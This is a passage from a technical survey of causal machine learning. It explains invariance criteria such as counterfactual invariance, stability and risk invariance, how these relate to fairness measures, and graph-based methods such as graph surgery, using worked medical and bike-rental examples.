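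More recent work in prominent journals has similar gaps. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 70% of them, the articles did not say what evidence supported the arrows, and only 15% reported involving experts. Three graphs showed a collider. The missing evidence is perhaps not a serious problem, since Tennant and colleagues consider citations for arrows arguably unnecessary and would rather see reasons for leaving arrows out. It is more troubling that in 54% of cases the analysis did not follow the graph. Some teams lacked data on a confounder they had drawn. Others adjusted for variables that did not need adjustment according to the graph, including some that were not in it. Deng and Du did not assess how far these departures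 changed the results.

Both surveys concern graphs for estimating effects. Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to a graph and are often used for prediction, have a related problem. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (2025) found that about two thirds of the networks it examined got their structure from experts, but only about a third of those came with a good description of how this was done. Only half of all the networks came with a statement of whether their arrows were meant to be causal. In *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks* (2025), three clinicians agreed on a graph for predicting cancer in high-risk patients, and its arrows stand for "causal or probabilistic relationships". Such a network may predict well, but a designer cannot use it to find spurious paths, because any arrow in it may represent a spurious association.

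## What it means for a model to respect the graph

To block a path, a designer must express that decision as a requirement on the model, because a trained network has no arrows to delete. Researchers have proposed several such requirements. Some are stricter than others, and some cannot be ranked because a model can meet either one while failing the other.

### Single cases and whole populations

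Counterfactual invariance is the strictest requirement on a model's predictions. Write f(X) for the prediction from input X, and X(v) for the input the same case would have produced if the nuisance attribute V had been v. Veitch and colleagues call f counterfactually invariant to V if f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) with probability one for all values v and v′. For an X-ray model, this means swapping the hospital's marker must not change the prediction for any patient.

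A weaker requirement concerns the distribution of predictions across a population. If someone put marker v on every X-ray, the model's predictions would have the distribution P(f(X) | do(V = v)). The model is invariant under do(V) if this distribution is the same for every v.

Suppose each X-ray shows a left and a right lung, and each lung's appearance agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases, independently of the other lung given the diagnosis. A model reads the left lung if the image carries marker A and the right lung if it carries marker B. Whether every image carried A or every image carried B, the model would call the same share of patients ill and misdiagnose 20% of all patients. But the two lungs disagree in 32% of patients (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and swapping the marker reverses the prediction for these patients. The model is therefore invariant under do(V), where V is the marker, but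 not counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more extreme case, in which V is a coin flip and the output depends on whether V differs from a second, hidden coin. Half of the outputs are positive whatever V is, but changing V reverses every output.

A model can also fail in a worse way without changing the overall distribution of its predictions. Suppose half of the patients are ill, and a model predicts illness when the opacity is present under marker A but when it is absent under marker B. The model classifies half of the patients as ill under either marker, but its accuracy is 80% with A and 20% with B. It is therefore more useful to require invariance under do(V) for sick and healthy patients separately, and the definition that Fawkes and Evans use allows this conditioning.

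*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes three levels, which are, from lowest to highest, observational, interventional and counterfactual. Each level determines the ones below it. For example, knowing how every patient's prediction would respond to the marker would be enough to work out the response of the whole population, but the population's response would not be enough to work out each patient's.

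### Stability and equal risk

Other definitions start from the differences between environments, such as hospitals. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, label an arrow unstable if its mechanism may change from one environment to another. For a set of features W, they call P(Y | W) stable if it is the same in all environments that share the graph, and a stable predictor is a model of such a distribution. They prove that P(Y | W) is stable if the mechanism that generates Y is stable and no open path between W and Y contains an unstable arrow.

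In the X-ray graph, suppose hospitals may change their markers, which makes the arrow H → V unstable. The path from X* to Y is a single stable arrow, so P(Y | X*) is stable. The path V ← H → Y contains the unstable arrow, so P(Y | V) is unstable.

Now suppose that hospitals may also start to admit a different mix of patients. This makes H → Y unstable, so P(Y | X*) is no longer stable either. When half of the patients have pneumonia, a patient with an opacity has an 80% chance of having it. When 10% have it, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A model that keeps predicting 80% is still counterfactually invariant to the marker, but it is not stable. Conversely, a detector of collapsed lungs that relies on chest drains is stable as long as doctors keep inserting drains in the same way, but it is not counterfactually invariant to drains, because adding one to the image changes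 its prediction. Neither property implies the other, because stability depends on which mechanisms the designer marks as unstable, while counterfactual invariance depends on which attribute the designer names.

Risk invariance concerns only the average error. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) define it for graphs like the X-ray one, in which V and Y are correlated but neither affects the other. A predictor is risk-invariant if its average loss stays the same however P(V | Y) changes, as long as P(Y), P(X* | Y) and the way X* and V produce the image stay fixed. In the earlier table of hospitals, the predictor that uses X* alone is risk-invariant and the marker-following model is not.

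Any predictor that ignores V is risk-invariant over this family, but a risk-invariant predictor may still use V. For example, the model that switches between lungs is wrong 20% of the time regardless of how the markers are distributed. With three possible diagnoses, a model could also mistake healthy patients for pneumonia cases under marker A and, at the same rate, for collapsed-lung cases under marker B. Its error rate would not change with the marker distribution, even though its predictions for healthy patients would depend on the marker.

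The choice of family also determines what the model may use. If every mechanism except the label's own may change arbitrarily, the safe predictor uses only the direct causes of the label. Much of the earlier work on causal prediction aimed for such a predictor. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that this leaves the model nothing to use in anti-causal tasks, where everything in the input is an effect of the label. They instead use a smaller family in which only the common cause of V and Y varies, so a diagnostic model can still use the opacity.

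### Deriving conditions that data can show

A designer cannot check counterfactual invariance on ordinary data, because no patient has two X-rays that differ only in the marker. The designer can instead check independence by comparing predictions across groups with different values of V. Predictions are independent of V, written f(X) ⊥ V, if they have the same distribution in every group. They are independent of V given Y, written f(X) ⊥ V | Y, if this holds among cases with the same label.

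Veitch and colleagues use the graph to work out which of the two conditions a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. Such a predictor can use only the part of the input that V does not affect, which is well defined if V takes discrete values. In the X-ray example this part is X*, and in the shop's reviews it includes the topic. Any independence between this part and V also holds for every function of the part, so it is enough to apply d-separation to the paths between the part and V.

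- In an anti-causal task, conditioning on Y blocks the confounding path, as in the X-ray graph. Sample selection would add the path X* ← Y → inclusion ← V, which is open because the dataset contains only included cases. Conditioning on Y blocks this path as well, so f(X) ⊥ V | Y.
- In a causal task with confounding but no selection, the path is topic → votes ← product type → sentiment. The votes are a collider, which keeps the path closed as long as nobody conditions on them. The condition is f(X) ⊥ V.
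- In a causal task with selection but no confounding, the path is topic → votes → inclusion ← sentiment. It is open, and conditioning on the votes blocks it, which suggests f(X) ⊥ V | Y. But the votes are also a collider on topic → votes ← detail ← sentiment, and conditioning on them would open that path. Veitch and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that once V and the unaffected part are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the label.

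The X-ray example shows how much the choice matters. The ideal predictor calls a patient ill whenever there is an opacity. At the high-pneumonia hospital, 90% of patients are ill. An opacity appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so the predictor calls 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of patients ill. At the other hospital, where 10% of patients are ill, it calls 0.08 + 0.18 = 26% ill.

| Share of patients whom the ideal predictor calls ill | With the high-pneumonia marker | With the low-pneumonia marker |
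|---|---|---|
| All patients | 74% | 26% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| Patients without pneumonia | 20% | 20% |

A designer who tested for f(X) ⊥ V would reject this predictor, even though it doesn't use the marker. It classifies more patients as ill at one hospital because more patients there are ill. The predictor passes the test within each diagnosis, but the marker-following model would fail it, because that model classifies 100% of pneumonia patients as ill under one marker and none under the other.

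Enforcing the wrong condition does more harm than a false alarm. Here, a predictor that uses X* alone can satisfy f(X) ⊥ V only by giving the same answer for everyone. A predictor that also uses the marker can satisfy the condition and do slightly better, so the condition encourages use of the marker, which it was meant to prevent. Even with the marker, a predictor that satisfies the condition is right in at most about 57% of training cases. One predictor that reaches this figure flags every opacity under the low-pneumonia marker but only about a third of those under the high-pneumonia marker.

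For the shop's reviews, by contrast, the test within each label would reject the right model. Suppose that half of the reviews have a useful topic and, independently, half are about books. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. A review gets many votes if its topic is useful or its product is a book. A model that uses only the topic predicts many votes for 50% of the positive reviews and 50% of the negative ones, so f(X) ⊥ V holds. Among the reviews that did get many votes, it predicts many votes for 50% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones, because a negative review gets many votes only if its topic is useful.

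Makar and colleagues make the unconditional test valid for anti-causal data by giving more weight to rare combinations of V and Y until the two are independent in the weighted data. With these weights, the ideal X-ray predictor classifies 50% of patients as ill under either marker. A later section covers this method and the penalties that enforce independence during training.

### No single condition fits every graph

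Kaur and colleagues sort nuisance attributes by their relation to the label. For each relation, they derive the conditions that X* satisfies, both when X* causes the label and when the label causes X*.

| Relation between V and Y | If X* causes Y | If Y causes X* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | X* ⊥ V, with or without conditioning on Y | X* ⊥ V, with or without conditioning on Y |
| The label causes the attribute | X* ⊥ V given Y | X* ⊥ V given Y |
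| Confounded | X* ⊥ V | X* ⊥ V given Y |
| Tied by sample selection | X* ⊥ V given Y | X* ⊥ V given Y |

These conditions assume that X* has the same distribution in every environment. If one hospital treats older patients whose lungs look different, only the versions that also condition on the environment remain valid, and the designer has to compare predictions within each hospital. A causal task with selection needs a further assumption, because selecting cases by their label can change how the label depends on X*. Kaur and colleagues note that either X* must fully determine the label, or the noise in that relationship must be unrelated to whatever drives the selection.

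Kaur and colleagues use the table's column for causal tasks to prove that any algorithm that always enforces the same independence condition is wrong for some dataset. They first show that the conditions in the table are necessary. If a predictor violates an independence that X* satisfies, some change in the association between V and Y changes its average loss, so the predictor is not risk-invariant. They then show that no condition holds in all four rows. X* ⊥ V fails if the label causes the attribute or if selection makes them dependent, and X* ⊥ V given Y fails under confounding. They offer this result as an explanation for benchmark studies in which methods that did well on one kind of shift did badly on another.

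A constant prediction satisfies every independence condition and is risk-invariant as long as P(Y) does not change, so the theorem can only concern predictors that use their input. In the column for anti-causal tasks, independence given Y holds in every row. A designer who is sure that the label causes the signal can therefore use that condition without determining why the attribute is associated with the label, provided the selection depends only on V and Y. In a causal task, the designer has to find out whether the association comes from confounding.

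### The same conditions in fairness research

When V is a protected attribute such as gender, these conditions are familiar fairness criteria. Demographic parity is f(X) ⊥ V. In university admissions, this means the model recommends the same share of men and women. Equalised odds is f(X) ⊥ V | Y, which means the model recommends the same share of men and women among applicants with the same true outcome. Counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, described in the previous section.

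Researchers usually treat demographic parity and equalised odds as rivals, since a model can rarely satisfy both. Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity if the graph describes a causal task with confounding, and equalised odds if it describes an anti-causal one. The ideal X-ray predictor, for example, meets equalised odds exactly and misses demographic parity by 48 percentage points. One could take counterfactual fairness as the basic aim and use the graph to choose the statistic, but Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that would be ethically sound. Unlike path-specific fairness, neither statistic distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable paths.

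### Passing the test without being invariant

The conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. The model that switches between lungs satisfies f(X) ⊥ V | Y, but its prediction still changes for 32% of patients when the marker changes. A test of the conditions can also miss a model's dependence on values of V that are absent from the training data, such as the marker of a hospital that has not opened yet. An unrecorded common cause of V and X can also hide an effect of V on the predictions by cancelling it out in the data.

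Fawkes and Evans show how little can be learned from the data, using an example where a binary attribute V can affect a binary output. Each case follows one of four rules: always 0, always 1, copy V, or reverse V. Suppose the output is 1 in half of the cases for either value of V. This could be because half of the cases are always 0 and half always 1, so no output depends on V, or because half copy V and half reverse it, so every output does. Both possibilities, and every mixture of them, produce the same data. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independences bounds how often a binary prediction would change with V.

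They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use no variable that V affects. If V affects every input, only constant predictions qualify. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, because gender or race may affect nearly everything in an applicant's file. It matters less for a marker in the corner of an X-ray, since the marker does not affect the pixels that show the lungs. A new scanner that alters every pixel is harder to judge, because the theorem allows exceptions. "Almost all" means all but a set of measure zero in the space of possible probabilities, and a real imaging process need not be typical of that space. For instance, Makar and colleagues assume that one can recover X* exactly from the image, which would be an exception.

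*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) gives graphical criteria under which a conditional independence is sufficient for counterfactual invariance. This does not contradict the negative result because, according to Fawkes and Evans, the paper's definition of counterfactual invariance compares distributions, not single cases.

An invariant model can also fail the test if the graph is wrong. For example, if the X-ray graph needs the arrow H → X* discussed earlier, the ideal predictor still ignores the marker, but f(X) ⊥ V | Y no longer holds. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the condition in such cases discards more information than necessary.

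### What invariance guarantees and what it costs

Veitch and colleagues connect invariance to accuracy on new data. They allow the shifts described in the previous section, in which only the common cause or the selection rule changes, and also require P(Y) to stay the same. Under certain conditions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors after any such shift. The loss here is either squared error or cross-entropy (a standard loss for predicted probabilities).

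The proof is short for anti-causal tasks. Let X* again be the part of the input that V does not affect. Neither the common cause nor the selection rule influences X* once Y is fixed, so P(X* | Y) is the same in both places. P(Y) is also the same by assumption, so Bayes' rule gives the same P(Y | X*), and the best prediction from X* does not change. If pneumonia becomes rarer, P(Y) changes, which is why the 80% in the earlier example dropped to 31%.

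Causal tasks need more assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, whether it comes from selection alone or confounding alone. With confounding, the label must also be a sum of separate contributions from the unaffected part, the common cause and noise. Otherwise, the common cause could alter the relationship that the model is supposed to learn. For instance, if a useful topic earned extra votes only for books, its value would depend on the share of books.

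The guarantee compares invariant predictors only with one another, and a predictor that uses V may beat them all, sometimes without any risk. Suppose a sign shows up on an X-ray only if the patient has pneumonia and the hospital uses a new scanner. The sign proves the disease, but an invariant model must ignore it because it would vanish on an old scanner. If the image contains nothing else of use, half of the patients are ill and half of the scanners are new, the invariant model is right half of the time. A model that predicts pneumonia when the sign is present and no pneumonia when it is absent is right in 75% of cases if scanner and disease are unrelated. Even if no pneumonia patient is ever examined on a new scanner, it does no worse than guessing. Veitch and colleagues, who give this case in abstract form, prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case loss if the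 association is purely spurious and every value of V occurs with more than one label.

More often, using V is a risk that improves predictions if the shift is small. Subbaswamy and colleagues measured this on hourly bike rentals, treating each season as an environment. One model used all the weather features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had selected as stable. In seasons other than the one used for training, the first model's mean squared error averaged 51 and the second's 58. But the gap between the best and worst results was 105 for the first model and 35 for the second. A bike company might reasonably prefer the lower average error, while a hospital that fears the worst case has more reason to use only the stable features.

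### Requirements on the fitted function

Some designers want the model to respond to a variable in a particular way. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia deaths that learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care. A designer could require that the predicted risk never fall when the asthma entry changes from no to yes and the other inputs stay the same. A designer who knew more could also specify the size of the effect.

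Such a rule constrains only one input, so the model could still learn the hospital's policy from a proxy, such as a prescription for an inhaler. The effect it requires also need not be a causal effect on the label. For example, a diagnostic model should predict a higher risk of pneumonia when there is an opacity, although the opacity does not cause pneumonia.

Interchange intervention training goes further and prescribes the network's internal workings. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a small causal model of how to compute the answer. The training then works as follows:

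1. The designer assigns a part of the network, such as a group of neurons, to each internal node of the causal model.
2. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source.
3. The training program runs the base input again, but replaces the value of one assigned part with its value from the source run.
4. It makes the same replacement in the causal model, which gives the correct answer for the mixed case.
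5. It adjusts the network to produce that answer.

If the network matches the causal model on every such swap, the causal model is an accurate simplified description of how the network computes its answer.

A network can give the correct output for every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues built one that decides whether two inputs are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). Its first unit is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and its second unit is 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1, which happens only when both inputs are true. If the first unit's value is taken from the input (true, false), where it is 0.45, and the second unit's value from (false, true), where it is 0.5, both units should stand for "true". But they add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The network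 agrees with the causal model on 81.25% of such swaps, and a single training update raised this to 100%.

On larger tasks, matching the internal parts sometimes helped with new data. In one, the image holds four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions. Ordinary training scored 99.1% on the training images but 0% on test images with the missing combinations, where interchange training scored 93.9%. This result required the extra information that the four positions play interchangeable roles, and without it the score was 0.09%. In a navigation task with movements in new directions, interchange training alone scored 0.26%. On a third task, deciding how two sentences relate, a model trained on extra examples generated from the causal model answered perfectly but agreed poorly with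 the causal model on swaps, so good behaviour on new inputs is possible without the prescribed structure.

The causal model in this method describes a computation, while the graphs in the previous sections describe where the data came from. A network could therefore match its causal model perfectly and still use a spurious path, if the designer included one in the model. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version for nuisance attributes. The source input differs from the base only in the irrelevant variables, and training penalises any change in the output after the swap. This comes close to enforcing counterfactual invariance directly, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in V and its effects. Such pairs are easy to create for a table if V affects no other column, but much harder for images or text.

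The designer must also decide which part of the network corresponds to each node. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that different assignments can give different results. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues had to assign each digit to the region of an early layer directly above it. Assigning digits to layers near the output did not work.

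## Tables of named variables: choosing inputs and removing unstable mechanisms

In a table, every input is a named column that the designer can locate in the graph. This makes it easier to block a path than with an image, where the marker and the cloudy patch are both part of one block of pixels. The simplest method is to remove the columns that carry the path.

### Dropping columns

The designer first turns the causal graph into a selection diagram by adding selection nodes. Each selection node points to one variable, whose mechanism may then differ between environments by any amount. Despite their name, these nodes do not represent sample selection. A variable without a selection node must respond to its direct causes in the same way in every environment. Leaving out a selection node is therefore a stronger claim than drawing one, just as leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing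 one.

The search for usable columns has three steps:

1. List every set of columns, including the empty set.
2. For each set, use d-separation to check whether the label Y is independent of all selection nodes once the columns in the set are known.
3. Train a model on each set that passes, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

A set of inputs that passes gives a stable predictor. In the X-ray example, if hospitals may change their markers, the search keeps the opacity and drops the marker.

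Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call this approach graph pruning and describe a case in which it leaves nothing to predict from. The task is to diagnose lung cancer (Y) from two columns, chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking (K) also matters, but nobody recorded it. The arrows are as follows:

- K → Y, because smoking causes lung cancer;
- K → A, because smoking also raises the risk of heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin;
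- Y → C, because lung cancer causes chest pain;
- A → C, because aspirin relieves it.

Prescribing policies differ between hospitals, so a selection node points to A. Some invented numbers show the consequences:

- Half of the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, which makes 12.5% of all patients.
- The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A second hospital has the reverse policy and gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers.
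- Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 40% and 10%.

| Columns used | Patient | Probability of cancer at the training hospital | Probability of cancer at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and pain | Takes aspirin, has pain | 45% | 26% |
| Aspirin | Takes aspirin | 17% | 8% |
| Pain | Has pain | 33% | 39% |
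| None | Any | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Taking aspirin is evidence of smoking at the training hospital and of not smoking at the second one. Dropping the aspirin column does not fix this, as the third row shows. Aspirin masks pain, and smokers at the second hospital seldom take it, so more of their cancers are painful. In the diagram, pain is a collider on the path Y → C ← A ← selection node, and a model that uses pain opens this path even without the aspirin column. Only the empty set of inputs is stable, and a model with no inputs predicts the same 12.5% for every patient.

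If the mechanism behind the label itself may change, a selection node points directly to Y, and even the empty set fails.

### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria's alternative, the graph surgery estimator, keeps the aspirin column but changes what the model can infer from it. For each patient, the estimator treats aspirin use as if someone had set it to the value in the record, which is the intervention do(A). This deletes the arrows into A, including the one from the selection node. Aspirin still helps to explain the presence or absence of pain, but no longer says anything about smoking. The result is

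P(Y, C | do(A)) = P(Y) × P(C | Y, A).

Neither factor on the right depends on the prescribing policy, and the designer can estimate both from ordinary training data. P(Y) is the share of patients with cancer, and P(C | Y, A) is a model that predicts pain from cancer and aspirin. For a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, the calculation is:

1. With cancer, the weight is 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05.
2. Without cancer, it is 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875.
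3. The probability of cancer is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0875), or about 36%.

An ordinary model starts from the 17% cancer rate among aspirin users at the training hospital, instead of the 12.5% rate among all patients, and predicts a 45% probability of cancer for this patient. At the second hospital, only 8% of aspirin users have cancer, and the true probability for this patient is 26%.

| Patient | Ordinary model (correct at the training hospital) | Truth at the second hospital | Graph surgery at either hospital |
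|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, pain | 45% | 26% | 36% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| No aspirin, pain | 26% | 45% | 36% |
| No aspirin, no pain | 2% | 5% | 3% |

Surgery still uses aspirin. Among patients without pain, it predicts a higher risk for those on aspirin (9% against 3%), because the drug may be hiding a symptom.

Surgery's 36% is wrong at both hospitals because the method trades some accuracy for stability. Measured by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), the ordinary model's error at the training hospital is 0.095 and surgery's is 0.098. At the second hospital, the ordinary model's error is 0.098 and surgery's is 0.090. Predicting 12.5% for every patient gives an error of 0.109 at both. If the policy moves gradually from the first hospital's to the second's, surgery becomes more accurate than the ordinary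 model once fewer than about 65% of smokers and more than 35% of non-smokers get aspirin. The ordinary model is the better choice if the designer expects smaller differences than that.

The example also shows that a stable predictor's average error can vary. Surgery makes the same prediction for the same record at every hospital, but its average error differs between the hospitals because they have different mixes of records.

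### Identification and the search for a predictor

In larger graphs, unrecorded variables can make an intervention's result impossible to calculate from the data. The general procedure therefore includes a test for this:

1. Redraw the diagram with only the recorded variables. An unrecorded common cause becomes a two-headed arrow, so smoking turns into Y ↔ A.
2. Collect the changing variables M, meaning those that a selection node points to.
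3. For every subset Z of the other inputs, consider the distribution P(Y | Z, do(M)).
4. Check whether this distribution is identifiable, which means that the diagram and the distribution of the recorded data together determine it. The ID algorithm, a standard tool of causal inference, answers this question and, if the answer is yes, returns a formula.
5. Fit the parts of each formula with any suitable model, measure the error on held-out training data, and keep the best predictor.

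Suppose aspirin also affected the risk of lung cancer directly. The association between aspirin and cancer would then mix this effect with the influence of smoking. Without records of smoking, no amount of data could separate the two, so P(Y | do(A)) would not be identifiable. For such cases, the procedure also tries intervening on the label. P(C | do(Y, A)) is still identifiable, since it equals P(C | Y, A), and rescaling it to sum to one over the two values of Y gives a predictor. The same method works if a selection node points to Y.

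For the patient with aspirin and pain, the resulting predictor gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, which would be the right probability if half of all patients had lung cancer. The figure is stable because it leaves out how common the disease is, so a doctor who took it for the patient's actual risk would be badly misled. Anyone who knows the local rate of the disease can put it back in with Bayes' rule.

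Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor the procedure returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable surgery estimator exists. Surgery also succeeds whenever dropping columns does, and in some cases where the only stable set of columns is the empty set or no stable set exists. The search is exhaustive, so the number of subsets to try doubles with each additional input and is about a million with 20 inputs outside M.

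They also prove that the best surgery estimator is the best predictor among all relations that stay the same across environments. For numerical labels and squared error, surgery has the lowest worst-case error of all continuous predictors, stable or unstable, if the full surgery estimator either reduces to an ordinary prediction from some set of columns or does not depend on the changing variables.

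An example of the second situation is predicting lung capacity from smoking and tar, if smoking affects lung capacity only through tar and an unrecorded trait affects both smoking and lung capacity. Smoking habits differ between countries, so a selection node points to smoking, and no set of columns is stable. Surgery predicts from

P(Y | tar, do(smoking)) = Σ P(Y | m, tar) × P(m),

where the sum runs over the levels of smoking m in the training data. Both factors can differ between countries. Their combination does not, because averaging over m in this way amounts to averaging over the unrecorded trait, whose distribution is the same everywhere. The lung-cancer example falls outside this stronger result, since its estimator does depend on aspirin.

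All of these guarantees hold only if the diagram is correct. If the designer forgets that hospitals also differ in how they record chest pain, surgery will rely on P(C | Y, A) as if it were the same at every hospital.

### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the lung-cancer graph with continuous variables and linear effects. They compared graph surgery with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, an existing method that looks for a stable set of columns by testing candidates across several training environments. They trained graph surgery on 1,000 examples from one environment and the other two methods on 10,000 examples from ten. They repeated this 500 times and tested each model in 100 new environments.

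When the prescribing policy varied, causal transfer learning should have selected no columns, but in 70% of runs it selected all of them, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression. Its tests evidently failed to detect the instability shown in the diagram. Surgery was the only consistently stable method, both in this experiment and in a second one where the mechanism behind the label varied. However, the test conditions favoured surgery. The coefficients in the training environments came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while the test coefficients in the first experiment ranged from −100 to 100. Ordinary regression had the lowest error in both experiments when the test conditions were close to the training conditions.

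The team also tried surgery on real data, 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals, without knowing the true graph. They predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. They assumed that unrecorded factors tied to the time of year affected both the weather and rentals, and that the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind changed with the season. Under these assumptions, no set of columns is stable. For each of two years, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. They also compared anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a size that the designer chooses. The table gives the mean squared errors.

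| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
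| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and was clearly worse than ordinary regression in two others. Its average error over the eight was 34.7, against 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that surgery tends to win where ordinary regression does badly, which they attribute to its stability. But in the third season of the second year, where ordinary regression had its highest error, surgery's error was seven points higher. So surgery improved neither the average nor the worst case here. Either the assumed graph was wrong or the seasons did not differ enough for stability to help, and we cannot tell which from this test. A later section covers a broader comparison of causal features against all features on 16 tasks.

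### Other ways to use a graph

Researchers have built causal knowledge into models for tables in several other ways. These methods differ in what the designer must supply, and most offer weaker guarantees.

| Approach | What the designer supplies | What follows if this is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping columns | A selection diagram | A stable predictor, if some set of columns passes |
| Graph surgery | A selection diagram, including unrecorded common causes | A stable predictor, if the intervention is identifiable |
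| Learning a graph during training | Only the data, assumed to come from some causal graph | A bound on the error in predicting all the columns, for new data from the same distribution |
| Wiring the network to the graph | The arrows that the network may use | A network that uses no other direct relations |
| Penalising learned effects | The shape of an input's effect and, for indirect effects, how other inputs respond | A network whose response comes close to that shape |
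| Recombining rows | The independences that the graph implies | Extra training rows that respect these independences |
| Reshuffling residuals | The full graph, with additive noise and no unrecorded common causes | Extra rows that respect the graph, and a lower expected error if all effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian |

Only the first two guarantees concern distribution shift. The others mostly help a model learn from limited data, which is a different benefit from blocking a spurious path.

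### Networks that follow a graph

*CASTLE* (Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2020) trains a network to learn the graph as a side task, so the designer does not need to supply one. The network predicts every column, including the label, from the other columns. The training loss adds three terms to the error on the label: the error in predicting all the columns, a penalty on large input weights so that few arrows remain, and a penalty on cycles.

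The third term is easiest to follow in the linear version. Let M be a square matrix in which entry (i, j) is the weight of column i in predicting column j, and let d be the number of inputs, so that there are d + 1 columns with the label. The term is

(tr(exp(M ∘ M)) − (d + 1))²,

where M ∘ M is M with every entry squared, and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The matrix exponential exp is a sum of the identity matrix and the powers of M ∘ M, each divided by a constant. The diagonal of the k-th power contains the products of squared weights around every loop of k arrows. If there are no loops, only the identity matrix contributes to the diagonal, the trace is d + 1 and the penalty is zero.

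With 500 simulated training rows, CASTLE had a mean squared error of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for a plain network and 0.79 for the best competing methods for reducing overfitting. It also had the best average in 11 of the 12 real-data comparisons in the main results, though several of the margins were much smaller than the variation between runs. All of these tests used new data from the same distribution as the training data. Kyono and colleagues acknowledge that the network will rely more on an easier predictor than on the label's causes if doing so gives a much lower error. CASTLE therefore offers no protection against a strong shortcut, such as a hospital marker that agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases.

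*Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2023) added a way for an expert to impose a graph on this network. If the graph has no arrow from one column to another, the training program fixes the corresponding input weights at zero. The expert can supply a complete graph, or rule out some arrows and let the network learn which of the others to use. Russo and Toni report predictive performance up to 2.4 times better than other regularised networks, with an input layer up to seven times smaller. Experts can also inspect and correct a learned graph, which a later section discusses.

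A network wired this way predicts each column only from its direct causes. This suits causal tasks, and it gives a stable predictor if the graph is complete, the label's mechanism stays fixed and no unrecorded variable affects both the label and its causes. In an anti-causal task, the network may have no inputs from which to predict the label. With the lung-cancer graph, it would give every patient the same probability, as graph pruning does.

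In *Causality-Informed Neural Networks for Regularized Learning in Regression Problems* (March 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues match the network's layout to the graph more closely. An algorithm learns a graph from the data, and experts remove implausible arrows and add missing ones. Variables without causes in the graph become inputs, and each of the others gets its own neuron, placed according to the direction of the arrows. Training penalises errors on all these neurons, so the network is trained to predict the intermediate variables as well as the label. Since improving one prediction can worsen another, the training program removes the conflicting part of each adjustment. The team can also add known relationships between particular variables as constraints. The network outperformed the rival models on five benchmark datasets, and both the experts' corrections and the added relationships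 improved its performance.

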